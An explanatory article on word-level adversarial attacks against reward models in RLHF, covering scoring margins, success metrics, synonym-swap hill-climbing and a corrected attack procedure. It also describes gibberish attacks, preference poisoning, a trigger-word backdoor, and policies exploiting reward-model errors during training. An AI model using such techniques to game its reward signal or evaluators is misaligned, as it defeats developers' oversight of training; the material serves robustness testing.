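# Word-level adversarial attacks on reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

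## What a reward model scores and what an attacker can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses people prefer. People cannot rate every response the model produces in training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly.

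A word-level adversarial attack on a reward model tests how much the model's score depends on wording. The attacker takes two answers that a person has already ranked and changes a few words in one or both. The attack works if the reward model now ranks the answers the other way round but a person would not.

### The three stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. In the second, the contractors ranked several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the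 rankings.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the policy drifted from the first-stage model. This penalty limits over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

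RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks whose results a program can verify, such as mathematics. Learned reward models matter most for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, because nobody can write such a program for them.

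The second stage uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors from the training group about 72% of the time. So for many pairs, the human ranking that an attack is supposed to preserve was already uncertain.

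### From comparisons to a margin

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number, the score, written $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To train the reward model, developers need a rule that relates the scores of two responses to a person's choice between them.

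The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Strengths have to be positive, while a neural network can output any number, so Lambert substitutes $p = e^{r}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x, y_w)}$ then gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

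where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the dispreferred one, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training lowers the ranking loss, $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, averaged over all the comparisons. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other and grows steadily as the order reverses. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, used this same loss to train the reward models whose consistency they tested.

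Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response 2.1 and the dispreferred one 1.2. The margin is 0.9, and $\sigma(0.9) = 1/(1 + 0.407)$, so the model predicts that about 71% of judgments would favour the preferred response. An attacker then replaces a few words in each response, changing the scores to 1.6 and 1.8. The margin is now $-0.2$ and the predicted preference about 45%. This is called a flip, because the margin has changed sign. If the original margin had been 3.0, the same drop of 1.1 would have lowered the prediction from 95% to 87% without changing the ranking, so pairs with small margins are easier to flip.

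### What the numbers can be compared with

A score of 2.1 has no fixed meaning on its own. If a developer added 100 to every score, the margins and the loss would not change. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model's scores before the reinforcement learning stage, so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

The ranking loss also allows scores to shift by a different constant for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, consider a second reward model $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt alone. Both responses to a prompt receive the same $c(x)$, which cancels in the margin. The two models therefore agree on every comparison within a prompt, even if $r'$ adds 5 to all answers to cooking questions and subtracts 5 from all answers to legal ones. The ranking loss is the same for both models,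 so a higher score on a cooking question than on a legal one does not prove that the answer is better.

In practice, the offsets evidently hold some information about which prompts have better answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score an estimate of the prompt's average, then picked the top 30% of responses from a mixed pool. For all six reward models in their main analysis, these responses were less helpful than those picked by raw score, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The ranking loss does not guarantee that the offsets hold this information, and a test that compares two responses to the same prompt does not need it.

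Comparing the margins of two different reward models is harder, because their scales differ as well as their offsets. In principle, the Bradley-Terry model supplies a common unit, since the margin is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first response. But a reward model that already ranks all its training pairs correctly can lower its loss further by scaling up every margin, so the size of the margins depends partly on how long and how hard the developers trained it. Also, some public reward models learned from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons, so the sigmoid of their margin need not be a probability.

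Reward models score on very different scales. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025), a paper on text generation, lists in its appendix the mean and standard deviation of the scores from six public reward models on one dataset. The last column below converts a fall of 1.0 in the margin into each model's standard deviations.

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | A fall of 1.0, in standard deviations |
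|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 0.78 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 0.95 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM | −3.57 | 2.69 | 0.37 |
| GRM | −2.99 | 3.84 | 0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward | −4.95 | 11.18 | 0.09 |
| Eurus-RM | 954.75 | 1,697.11 | 0.0006 |

An attack that cuts the margin by 1.0 would have a large effect on QRM and a negligible one on Eurus-RM, so scores from different reward models have to be rescaled before they are pooled or compared. *DARC* (2026), for instance, subtracts a reward model's mean score over the candidate answers to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation. Flips can be compared without rescaling, because shifting all of a model's scores or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of a margin.

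### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The American standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as a sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where an attacker can adjust pixels by amounts no viewer would notice.

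Readers notice a changed character or word far more easily than a changed pixel, and the altered sentence often sounds less natural (*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, 2022). Attackers who edit text therefore usually settle for changes that a reader can see but would consider unimportant.

Researchers sort these edits by the size of the unit that changes. In the sentence "The museum opens at nine and is free on Sundays", a character-level edit might turn "museum" into "musuem". Such edits can disrupt how a model splits text into tokens, but, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a spell-checker catches them easily. A word-level edit might change "opens" to "starts", drop "and", or swap two neighbouring words. A sentence-level edit rewrites the whole sentence, for example as "You pay nothing on Sundays,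 and the doors open at nine."

Word-level edits leave words correctly spelled, so a spell-checker won't catch them, and a program can generate thousands with little computation. But they can also change the meaning of the text. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) defines them to include replacing words with synonyms or antonyms, as well as randomly deleting, inserting and reordering words. Under this definition, replacing "opens" with "starts" and replacing "free" with "costly" are both word-level edits. So is deleting a single "not", which can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

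Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, treat content injection as a separate family of attacks, in which the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence and leaves the existing words unchanged. They also say reward models suit this kind of test because a computer can detect a failure by checking whether a rejected response scores above the chosen one. When an attacker tries to make a chatbot produce something harmful, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful.

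That covers only the model's side of the comparison. The human side appears in the definition from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026). Let $h$ stand for the reward that people implicitly assign, and mark edited text with a tilde. An edit exposes an instability if

$$h(x, y_w) > h(x, y_l) \quad \text{and} \quad h(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_w) > h(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_l),$$

while the reward model ranks the original pair correctly and the edited pair wrongly. The definition also requires the edited responses to keep the substance of the originals. An edit that leaves the human ranking standing is called label-preserving. Nobody can compute $h$, so any claim that an edit meets the condition rests on human judgment or on some stand-in for it.

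In one pair from the same paper, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The preferred response suggests deep breaths and mindfulness instead of alcohol, and the dispreferred one expresses pleasure that the user enjoys drinking. Both responses are then lightly reworded, for example by changing "taking a few deep breaths" to "try some deep breathing". Their advice and friendly tone stay the same, but the reward model now scores the response endorsing drinking higher.

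### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) distinguishes black-box attackers, who see only the model's outputs, from white-box attackers, who also have its parameters and gradients. For a reward model, a gradient shows how the score would respond to a tiny change in the numerical representation of each token, so an attacker can use it to guess which words to edit before trying any edits. Among the word and token edits that Tamber and colleagues tested, only the gradient-guided swaps needed white-box access, while the others relied on scores.

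A reward model's score usually changes a little with every edit, so a black-box attacker who sees only the scores can keep the edits that move it in the right direction and build on them. With a text classifier that returns only a label, the attacker can't see any progress until the label changes. Developers who test their own reward model have white-box access, as does anyone who downloads a public one.

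All these attacks change only the text that goes into the reward model, not the model itself. Poisoning instead corrupts the training data. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed the human labels on 0.3% of the comparisons in a safety dataset and reached their goal almost every time. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants a trigger, such as the word "SUDO" in the prompt, which reverses the model's ranking whenever it appears. Both require access to the training data, which is not needed to test a finished reward model.

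### Why test a reward model at all

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy on a benchmark of human comparisons, but a model with high accuracy there can still make gross errors on text unlike the benchmark's. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) gives an extreme example. It attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which held first place on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The attack trained a language model to scramble its tokens into nonsense while raising the reward model's score. In the two versions of the attack, 97.6% and 100% of the results outscored the corresponding answers from GPT-5. Gibberish is very different from a careful synonym swap, since no reader would prefer it.

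It makes sense to look for such errors between the second and third stages of RLHF, after the reward model is finished and before any policy has trained against it. A developer can still retrain or replace the reward model then. Once reinforcement learning begins, the policy itself acts as an attacker on the reward model and learns to answer in ways that exploit the errors it finds.

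## Deciding which response to edit and what counts as success

An attacker can shrink the margin by lowering the preferred response's score, raising the dispreferred response's score, or doing both, and the choice can determine whether the attack succeeds. In the earlier example, edits lowered the preferred response's score from 2.1 to 1.6 and raised the dispreferred response's score from 1.2 to 1.8, which reversed the ranking. Either change alone would have left the preferred response ahead, at 1.6 to 1.2 or 2.1 to 1.8, so a tester who edited only one response would have recorded a failed attack.

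### Editing one response or both

Tamber and colleagues edit only the dispreferred response in their word and token swaps, and count a success when it outscores the preferred one. This is the closest of the three designs to reinforcement learning, where a policy learns to give bad answers if they score highly. It also makes the human ranking easier to defend. If the edits garble the dispreferred response, people will like it even less, so a reward model that now ranks it first is clearly wrong.

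The tester still has to watch for edits that improve the dispreferred response. One dispreferred response in the same paper gives instructions for building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 word swaps, its closing lines included a warning, in broken English, that sharing such content is dangerous and illegal, so some of the rise in its score may be justified.

When the attacker instead edits the preferred response, the danger is that the edits make it worse. A reward model should lower its score for an answer that has become ungrammatical or false. This design tests whether a good answer keeps its reward when reworded, so every edit has to leave the answer about as good as the original.

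Shen and colleagues edit both responses, as do two of the attacks in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. One of these attacks rewords both responses, and the other appends a warning to the preferred response ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and an endorsement to the dispreferred one. Editing both responses can flip the reward model's preference on pairs where editing either one alone cannot, but the tester then has to check that the preferred response got no worse and the dispreferred one got no better.

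### Splitting a two-sided attack in two

For a reward model that scores each response separately, a two-sided attack is just two one-sided attacks. Let $A$ be the set of permitted versions of the preferred response and $B$ the set of permitted versions of the dispreferred one, both including the originals. Then

$$\min_{a \in A,\, b \in B} \big[r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big] = \min_{a \in A} r(x,a) - \max_{b \in B} r(x,b).$$

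The margin is the preferred response's score minus the dispreferred response's score, so the attacker minimizes it by pairing the lowest-scoring reachable version of the preferred response with the highest-scoring reachable version of the dispreferred one.

With 100 versions of each response, this lets the attacker find the worst of the 10,000 possible pairs with only 200 scorings. The tester can also report how much the edits to each response contributed. With longer texts, nobody can score every permitted version, so the smallest margin a search finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum.

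The split depends on the attacker being free to choose each edit without regard to the other, and three things can interfere with that:

- **A shared budget.** If the attacker may make ten edits in total, every edit to one response leaves fewer for the other. The attacker can still find the lowest and highest scores for each number of edits separately, then pick the best way to divide the ten.
- **Edits to the prompt.** Both scores depend on the prompt, so changing it moves both at once. The split then holds only within each version of the prompt.
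- **The human ranking.** Suppose people would rate the two responses 7 and 6. An edit that lowers the first to 6.4 preserves the ranking, and so does an edit that raises the second to 6.6. Together they reverse it. The tester therefore has to compare the two edited responses with each other, not only with the originals.

If the human ranking rules out some combinations, the formula still gives a worst case, because removing pairs can't make the smallest margin smaller.

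### Judges that read both answers

Some systems compare responses instead of scoring each one separately. For example, a developer may give a language model the prompt and both answers and ask which is better. Such a judge has no $r(x,a)$ to minimise, because its assessment of one answer can depend on the other. A confident phrase may help an answer a lot if the other answer is hesitant, but not if it is equally confident. These judges can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which separate scores could not reproduce. An attacker with 100 versions of each answer may have to run all 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 if the order of the answers also affects the result.

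In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four open language models as judges and recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, and in 9% when they scored each answer alone. The rewrites changed more than single words. The percentages measure sensitivity, not error, because the comparison was with each judge's own first verdict rather than with human labels. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) had already linked direct comparison to stronger bias.

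Ties explain part of the gap. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, Tripathi and colleagues found that scoring them separately produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparing them directly produced ties in only 2% to 7%. When a judge picks a winner between such answers, small differences in style can decide the choice.

The choice can even change between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave two sets of answers average scores only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale, but still picked winners when it compared the answers directly. It often reversed its picks on repeated runs, including on questions where the scores hardly differed.

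This randomness can make a useless attack look strong. Suppose a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts when run again on the same input. An attacker who tries up to 20 edits that have no effect, stopping at the first reversal, would succeed on $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of pairs if the runs are independent. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on decision-making models, therefore compares every success rate with a noise floor from identical re-runs. For a fair comparison, the baseline should allow as many runs as the attack. Reward models that output a score are much less affected because they give the same text nearly the same score each time.

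### Margins, flips and the number of edits

Attackers need a score to guide their edits and a condition for stopping, and the two can differ. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for attacks on language models, puts both in a component called the goal function, which checks whether an edited text succeeds and rates how close it has come. An attack on a reward model can choose edits that reduce the margin between two responses' scores and stop when the model's preference flips.

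The three invented pairs below show how much the condition matters. The attacker edits only the dispreferred response.

| Pair | Preferred score | Dispreferred score, before and after | Margin, before and after | Any rise? | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 1.0 → 0.9 | Yes | No |
| B | 5.0 | 1.0 → 4.5 | 4.0 → 0.5 | Yes | No |
| C | 2.0 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 0.1 → −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

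Counting any reduction in the margin as a success is the weakest criterion. Almost any edit changes the score a little, so an attacker who tries a few will soon find one that reduces the margin. Pair A would count as a success, though nothing of interest has happened. The size of the reduction is more informative, provided the tester compares it with the spread of that model's scores. This criterion picks out pair B, where the reward model nearly ranked a much worse answer first.

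Counting any rise in score as a success has the same weakness, but it makes sense when the edit could not improve the text. Tamber and colleagues use this criterion when they insert an unrelated sentence into the preferred response. A rise there widens the margin, so looking only for flips would miss the error. They also count any rise after a single word swap, but warn that small rises may not be noteworthy because many replacements suggested by a language model may fit the context.

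A flip has a clear meaning and doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores, but it ignores how much the score changed. Pair C counts with a rise of 0.2, while pair B doesn't count with a rise of 3.5. A narrow flip also counts the same as a wide one. The two attacks in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* outscored GPT-5's answers almost equally often, but the average score was 16 points above GPT-5's in one and 26 points above in the other.

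When an attack succeeds on nearly every pair, the number of edits needed for a flip can still separate a fragile model from a sturdier one. But averaging this number requires assigning a value to failed attacks. Tamber and colleagues search for up to 512 steps and record a failed attack as 512, so the average depends on the step limit. If six of ten attacks succeed after 40 steps each and four fail, the average is 229 steps. With a limit of 1,024 steps and the same four failures, it would be 434 for the same model. Reporting the share of pairs flipped after 10, 50 and 200 steps would avoid this problem. Shen and colleagues do something similar when they plot accuracy after each round of edits.

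### A flip that counts as an error

None of these criteria involves human judgment, but a flip is an error only if people would still prefer the same response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes this condition in the definition given earlier, which calls a pair unstable if at least one edit flips the reward model's ranking while the human ranking stays the same. A successful attack therefore proves that a pair is unstable, provided the human ranking held, while a failed attack shows only that the search did not find such an edit. The same reasoning applies when the paper's attacker appends warnings and endorsements. The attacker tries five matched pairs of phrases in order and keeps the first that flips the ranking, so a success shows that at least one pair works but not how well a typical pair would.

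The definition requires the dispreferred response to score strictly higher after the edit, whereas the paper's algorithms also accept a tie. The difference hardly matters for a reward model whose scores have many decimal places, but it could change the result a lot for a judge that gives whole-number scores.

### Success rate and adversarial accuracy

Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs. The reward model ranks 700 correctly at first, and the attack flips 280 of those without disturbing the human ranking. The attack success rate is 280 out of 700, or 40%. The adversarial accuracy, the share of all pairs still ranked correctly, is 420 out of 1,000, or 42%. If the pairs that were wrong at first stay wrong, then

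$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \text{initial accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

which here is $0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.42$.

Other papers calculate the attack success rate differently. *TextDecepter* (2020), which attacks text classifiers, uses the fall in accuracy. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides the number of wrong predictions by the number of adversarial examples. If the attacker had edited all 1,000 pairs, that calculation would include the 300 that were wrong from the start.

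| Definition of attack success rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips among pairs ranked correctly at first | 280 / 700 | 40% |
| Fall in accuracy (*TextDecepter*) | 70% − 42% | 28 points |
| Wrong rankings among all edited pairs (*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense*) | (300 + 280) / 1,000 | 58% |

Success rate and adversarial accuracy can also rank two models differently. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a test on pairs from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about facts. Rewording flipped 63.1% of the pairs that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model had ranked correctly, and 60.0% for another model, Beaver-7B, so Beaver looks slightly more robust by success rate. Skywork has the higher adversarial accuracy, about 10% against Beaver's 6%, because it ranked 28.4% of the pairs correctly before the rewording and Beaver ranked only 14.4%. A tester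 needs the success rate to judge how fragile the correct rankings are, and adversarial accuracy to judge how many are left.

### Filtered pairs and noisy labels

Both measures depend on which pairs the tester keeps. If the tester discards the 300 pairs that the model got wrong, the success rate stays at 40% but the adversarial accuracy rises to 60%. If 400 of the remaining 700 pairs had large margins and only 60 of those flipped, testing only those 400 would give a success rate of 15%, and testing only the other 300 would give 73%.

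Tamber and colleagues dropped every prompt on which any tested model had scored a dispreferred response above the preferred one, then drew 100 from the rest. All the models could then be compared on the same prompts, starting from 100% accuracy. This filter probably also favours clear-cut comparisons, and adding one weak model to the test would remove prompts for all the others. *Preference Instability* filters more heavily when it tests repairs, keeping only pairs that the attack has already flipped. The unrepaired model therefore has 100% accuracy before the edits and 0% after them, regardless of the attack's success rate.

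Noisy human labels also make flips harder to interpret. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a population. If 55% of people prefer the first answer, a single annotator will choose the second 45% of the time. A reward model that had learned this split exactly would give the pair a margin of 0.2, since $\sigma(0.2)$ is about 0.55. An edit that moves the margin to −0.2 shifts the prediction by only ten percentage points, yet it counts as a flip. Pairs on which people disagree are therefore likely to be the easiest to flip, and those flips are the least meaningful.

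Some labels are wrong. If a reward model's initial preference matches a wrong label, an edit that flips the preference makes the model favor the better answer, but the tester records an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that label noise varies widely between public preference datasets and comes close to 50% in the worst case, where the labels would carry almost no information. Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results separately for pairs with broad agreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, similarly separates objective preferences from potentially controversial ones.

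### What to report

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Otherwise it is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. For a word-level attack on a reward model, that means reporting:

- which response the attacker edited, which edits the rules allowed, and whether the prompt stayed fixed;
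- the condition for success, including the treatment of ties and of failed attacks;
- the source of the pairs, any filtering, and how far annotators agreed on the labels;
- the number of pairs, the number ranked correctly at first and the number flipped, so that readers can work out whichever rate they need;
- the margins before and after the attack, with the standard deviation of the model's scores;
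- the attack budget in edits, steps and scorings, and the share of words changed in successful attacks;
- who or what checked the human ranking after the edits, and how many edited pairs passed;
- for a judge that reads both answers, the order in which it saw them and how often it reversed itself on unedited text.

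## Random synonym edits that are kept when they help

The simplest way to attack both responses is to edit them at random, score the results and keep any edit that moves a score in the direction the attacker wants. Shen and colleagues describe such a procedure, the Vanilla Attack, in an appendix to their 2023 study. They ran it alongside five established text attacks and deliberately kept it simple. It takes its edits from an ordinary data-augmentation tool and has no method for identifying the words that matter.

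Developers normally use data augmentation to add slightly altered copies of each example to a model's training data. An attacker can use it to generate candidate edits. The attack needs only the reward model's scores, so it works with black-box access.

### One round of the attack

The attacker starts with a prompt, a preferred response, a dispreferred response and a tool that returns a randomly altered copy of any text. The algorithm scores the two original responses and sets a limit on the number of rounds, equal to the length of the longer response. Each round then has five steps:

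1. The tool makes an altered copy of the current version of each response.
2. The reward model scores both copies.
3. If the copy of the preferred response scores lower than the current version, it becomes the current version.
4. If the copy of the dispreferred response scores higher than the current version, it becomes the current version.
5. If the preferred copy from this round scores below the dispreferred copy from this round, the attack stops and returns the two copies.

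If the limit passes without a flip, the attack reports failure.

Steps 3 and 4 guarantee that the attack never loses ground. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the scores of the current preferred and dispreferred versions after round $t$, and let $a_t^*$ and $b_t^*$ be the scores of the copies proposed in that round. Then

$$a_t = \min(a_{t-1}, a_t^*), \qquad b_t = \max(b_{t-1}, b_t^*),$$

so $a_t - b_t \le a_{t-1} - b_{t-1}$. The margin can stay where it is or shrink, but it can't grow. Computer scientists call this kind of search hill climbing.

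Keeping only the edits that help can shrink the margin substantially, even when random edits have no effect on average. Suppose each edit changes a response's score by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and each round edits both responses once. If the attacker kept every edit, the average margin after 20 rounds would be unchanged, with a standard deviation of about 0.63. If the attacker kept only the edits that help, each response's score would move by an average of about 0.04 per round ($0.1/\sqrt{2\pi}$) in the attacker's favor, so the margin would shrink by about 0.08 per round and 1.6 over 20 rounds. In practice, the margin would shrink more slowly as the attacker used up the most effective synonyms.

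Shen and colleagues report the reward model's accuracy after each round of edits and take its decline as evidence that reward models are inconsistent. If they measured accuracy on the versions the attack had kept, it could not have risen, because the attack never keeps an edit that widens a pair's margin. Some decline would then be almost inevitable, and only its steepness would be informative.

### Cost and length

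Each round requires two scorings, one for each response, and scoring the originals adds two more, so an attack of $T$ rounds uses $2 + 2T$ scorings. For a pair whose longer response has 200 words, a failed attack would take 402 scorings. The rounds must run one after another, since each starts from the result of the last, but a tester can attack many pairs in parallel.

Tying the limit to length gives the attack more attempts on longer answers. With the drift of 0.08 per round from the example above, erasing a margin of 3.0 would take about 38 rounds, which is more than a pair of 20-word answers would allow but within the limit for a pair of 100-word answers. A single word probably matters less in a long answer, which would offset some of this advantage. But a higher flip rate for long answers doesn't by itself show whether the reward model is worse at judging them or the attack had more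 rounds.

The limit is also high relative to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred answer has 20 words and the dispreferred one has 200, both get 200 rounds, which is enough to replace every word of the short answer several times. The paper doesn't specify whether it measures length in words, tokens or characters. A 200-word answer has well over 1,000 characters, so the choice could change the limit about fivefold.

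### A trace with invented scores

Suppose the preferred response starts with a score of 1.8 and the dispreferred one with 0.9, and the tool's copies get the scores in the second column below.

| Round | Scores of the new copies | Scores of the kept versions | Kept margin | Are the new copies flipped? | Are the kept versions flipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.8, 0.9 | 0.9 | – | No |
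| 1 | 1.5, 0.7 | 1.5, 0.9 | 0.6 | No | No |
| 2 | 1.6, 1.3 | 1.5, 1.3 | 0.2 | No | No |
| 3 | 1.2, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.3 | −0.1 | No | **Yes** |
| 4 | 1.0, 1.4 | 1.0, 1.4 | −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

In round 1, both new copies score lower than before, so the attack keeps the preferred one and discards the dispreferred one. In round 2, it keeps the new dispreferred copy and discards the new preferred one. In round 3, the preferred response's score drops to 1.2, below the 1.3 that the dispreferred response reached in round 2, so the pair is now flipped.

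The algorithm as printed does not detect the success in round 3, because its stopping test compares the two copies made in that round. Those score 1.2 and 1.1, so the preferred response still appears to be ahead. The algorithm stops only after round 4, when both new copies happen to favor the attacker. Here the mistake adds one round and two scorings. With a limit of three rounds, the algorithm would have reported failure even though it had already found a successful attack.

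With the same random edits, a corrected test would find every flip that the printed test finds, sometimes sooner, and possibly others. The kept preferred version never scores higher than the new copy, and the kept dispreferred version never scores lower, so whenever the new copies are flipped, the kept versions are flipped at least as far. The difference between the tests should be small when each edit changes one word, since a new copy then scores close to the version it came from, but it could be larger when each edit changes many words.

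By the end of round 3 in the trace, the margin had fallen by 1.0. The preferred response contributed 0.6 of that drop and the dispreferred response 0.4.

### What else is missing from the printed version

The stopping test is one of several problems with the algorithm in the 2023 paper. Shen and colleagues kept the same algorithm in the revised paper they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

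- **The counter never moves.** The loop runs while a counter $i$ is below the length limit, but no line adds 1 to $i$. Taken literally, the attack would continue until it found a flip and could never report failure. This is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, since the experiments did end.
- **Nothing checks the meaning.** The text of the appendix sets two goals for an attack: it should make the reward model choose wrongly, and the edited response should stay close in meaning to the original. The algorithm pursues only the first. It accepts any edit that moves the score, including one that makes a correct answer false.
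- **The text and the algorithm disagree about what to edit.** The text describes an attacker who alters one response, the one people preferred. The algorithm alters both. The text may be a general description that also covers the five other attacks. If those attacks edited only the preferred response, the Vanilla Attack had an advantage over them that has nothing to do with its method.
- **Nothing checks the starting order.** If the reward model ranks the pair wrongly to begin with, the attack can "succeed" in its first round without having achieved anything. The text assumes a correctly ranked pair, but the algorithm doesn't enforce it. The check matters for these models: in the same study, a reward model built on LLaMa-7B ranked only 67% of the pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange correctly before any attack.

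The experiments may not have followed the printed limit either. The plots extend to at least 17 perturbations for the Vanilla Attack and about eight for the other attacks. Many of the StackExchange answers in the paper are far longer than 17 words, so either the authors used a different limit or they plotted only the early rounds. They also don't define "perturbation", which could mean one changed word or one call to the augmentation tool.

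### Where the synonyms come from

Both versions of the paper also omit which augmentation tool the attack used and its settings. For ConvexDA, a training method meant to make reward models more consistent, they name nlpaug, an open-source Python library. It was used to replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, or PPDB, a database of paraphrases. Using nlpaug for the attack as well would have been natural, but that is a guess. The ICLR version also tests ConvexDA with three paraphrasing models, which would not fit the description of the Vanilla Attack as purely word-level. The paper links to a code repository, which is the first place to check when trying to reproduce its curves.

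According to its source code, nlpaug, a typical synonym tool, splits the text into words and labels each with its part of speech. It skips determiners such as "the" and any words the user has excluded, then selects words at random from the rest. It replaces each selected word with a random synonym that has the same part of speech, matching the original capitalization. If it can't map the label to a part of speech in the synonym database, it accepts synonyms of any part of speech. It doesn't check whether the new word fits the rest of the sentence.

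In the earlier example, "The museum opens at nine and is free on Sundays", the tool could replace "free" with "complimentary", a WordNet synonym that works here. But WordNet also lists "liberal", as in a free translation, and "spare", as in a free hour. Both are adjectives, so the tool could produce "The museum opens at nine and is liberal on Sundays". The tool doesn't adjust word endings, and WordNet stores verbs in their basic form, so "opens" can become "open up".

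According to the nlpaug documentation, one call tries to change 30% of the words by default, with a minimum of one and a maximum of ten. That means three words in the ten-word museum sentence, and ten in any answer longer than about 33 words. If the attack kept 12 such copies of a 200-word answer, it could have made up to 120 replacements, though some would change the same word more than once.

Large edits are inefficient if the aim is to change as few words as possible. If the effects of single-word changes are independent, average zero and add up, a bundle of ten changes typically moves the score $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as much as a single change. Single-word edits therefore gain about three times as much per word changed, but they need about three times as many rounds. Setting both the minimum and the maximum to one makes nlpaug change a single word per call, so the number of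 kept rounds is an upper limit on the number of changed words.

Some text should not be edited at all. The StackExchange answers in the study include computer code, and replacing a function name with a synonym breaks the program. A tester can exclude code, numbers, names and negations before the attack begins by giving the tool a list of protected words and a pattern for recognising others.

### A corrected procedure

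A tester who wants to use the attack can repair it as follows.

1. Score the two original responses. If the preferred one doesn't score higher, record the pair as wrong from the start and leave it out of the attack.
2. Choose a limit on the number of rounds. Use the same limit for every pair, or report the results separately for short and long answers.
3. In each round, make a random edit to the current version of each response, preferably changing one word at a time.
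4. Compare each edited response with its original, and discard edits that change the meaning too much. Draw a replacement up to a fixed number of times. If none passes, leave that response unchanged for the round.
5. Score the edits that remain. Keep an edit to the preferred response only if its score fell, and an edit to the dispreferred response only if its score rose.
6. Compare the scores of the kept versions. If the dispreferred response is now ahead, stop and return those versions, along with the number of rounds, scorings and changed words.
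7. Otherwise add one to the counter and continue. At the limit, record a failure and the final margin.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used a check like the one in step 4. Their benchmark alters reward-model inputs in 28 ways, three of which, including random word deletion, could easily distort the text. For those three, they used a language model to convert the original and altered texts into lists of numbers and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. If an altered text failed, they drew another, up to ten times, and excluded the example if none passed. Such a check uses none of the budget for reward-model scorings.

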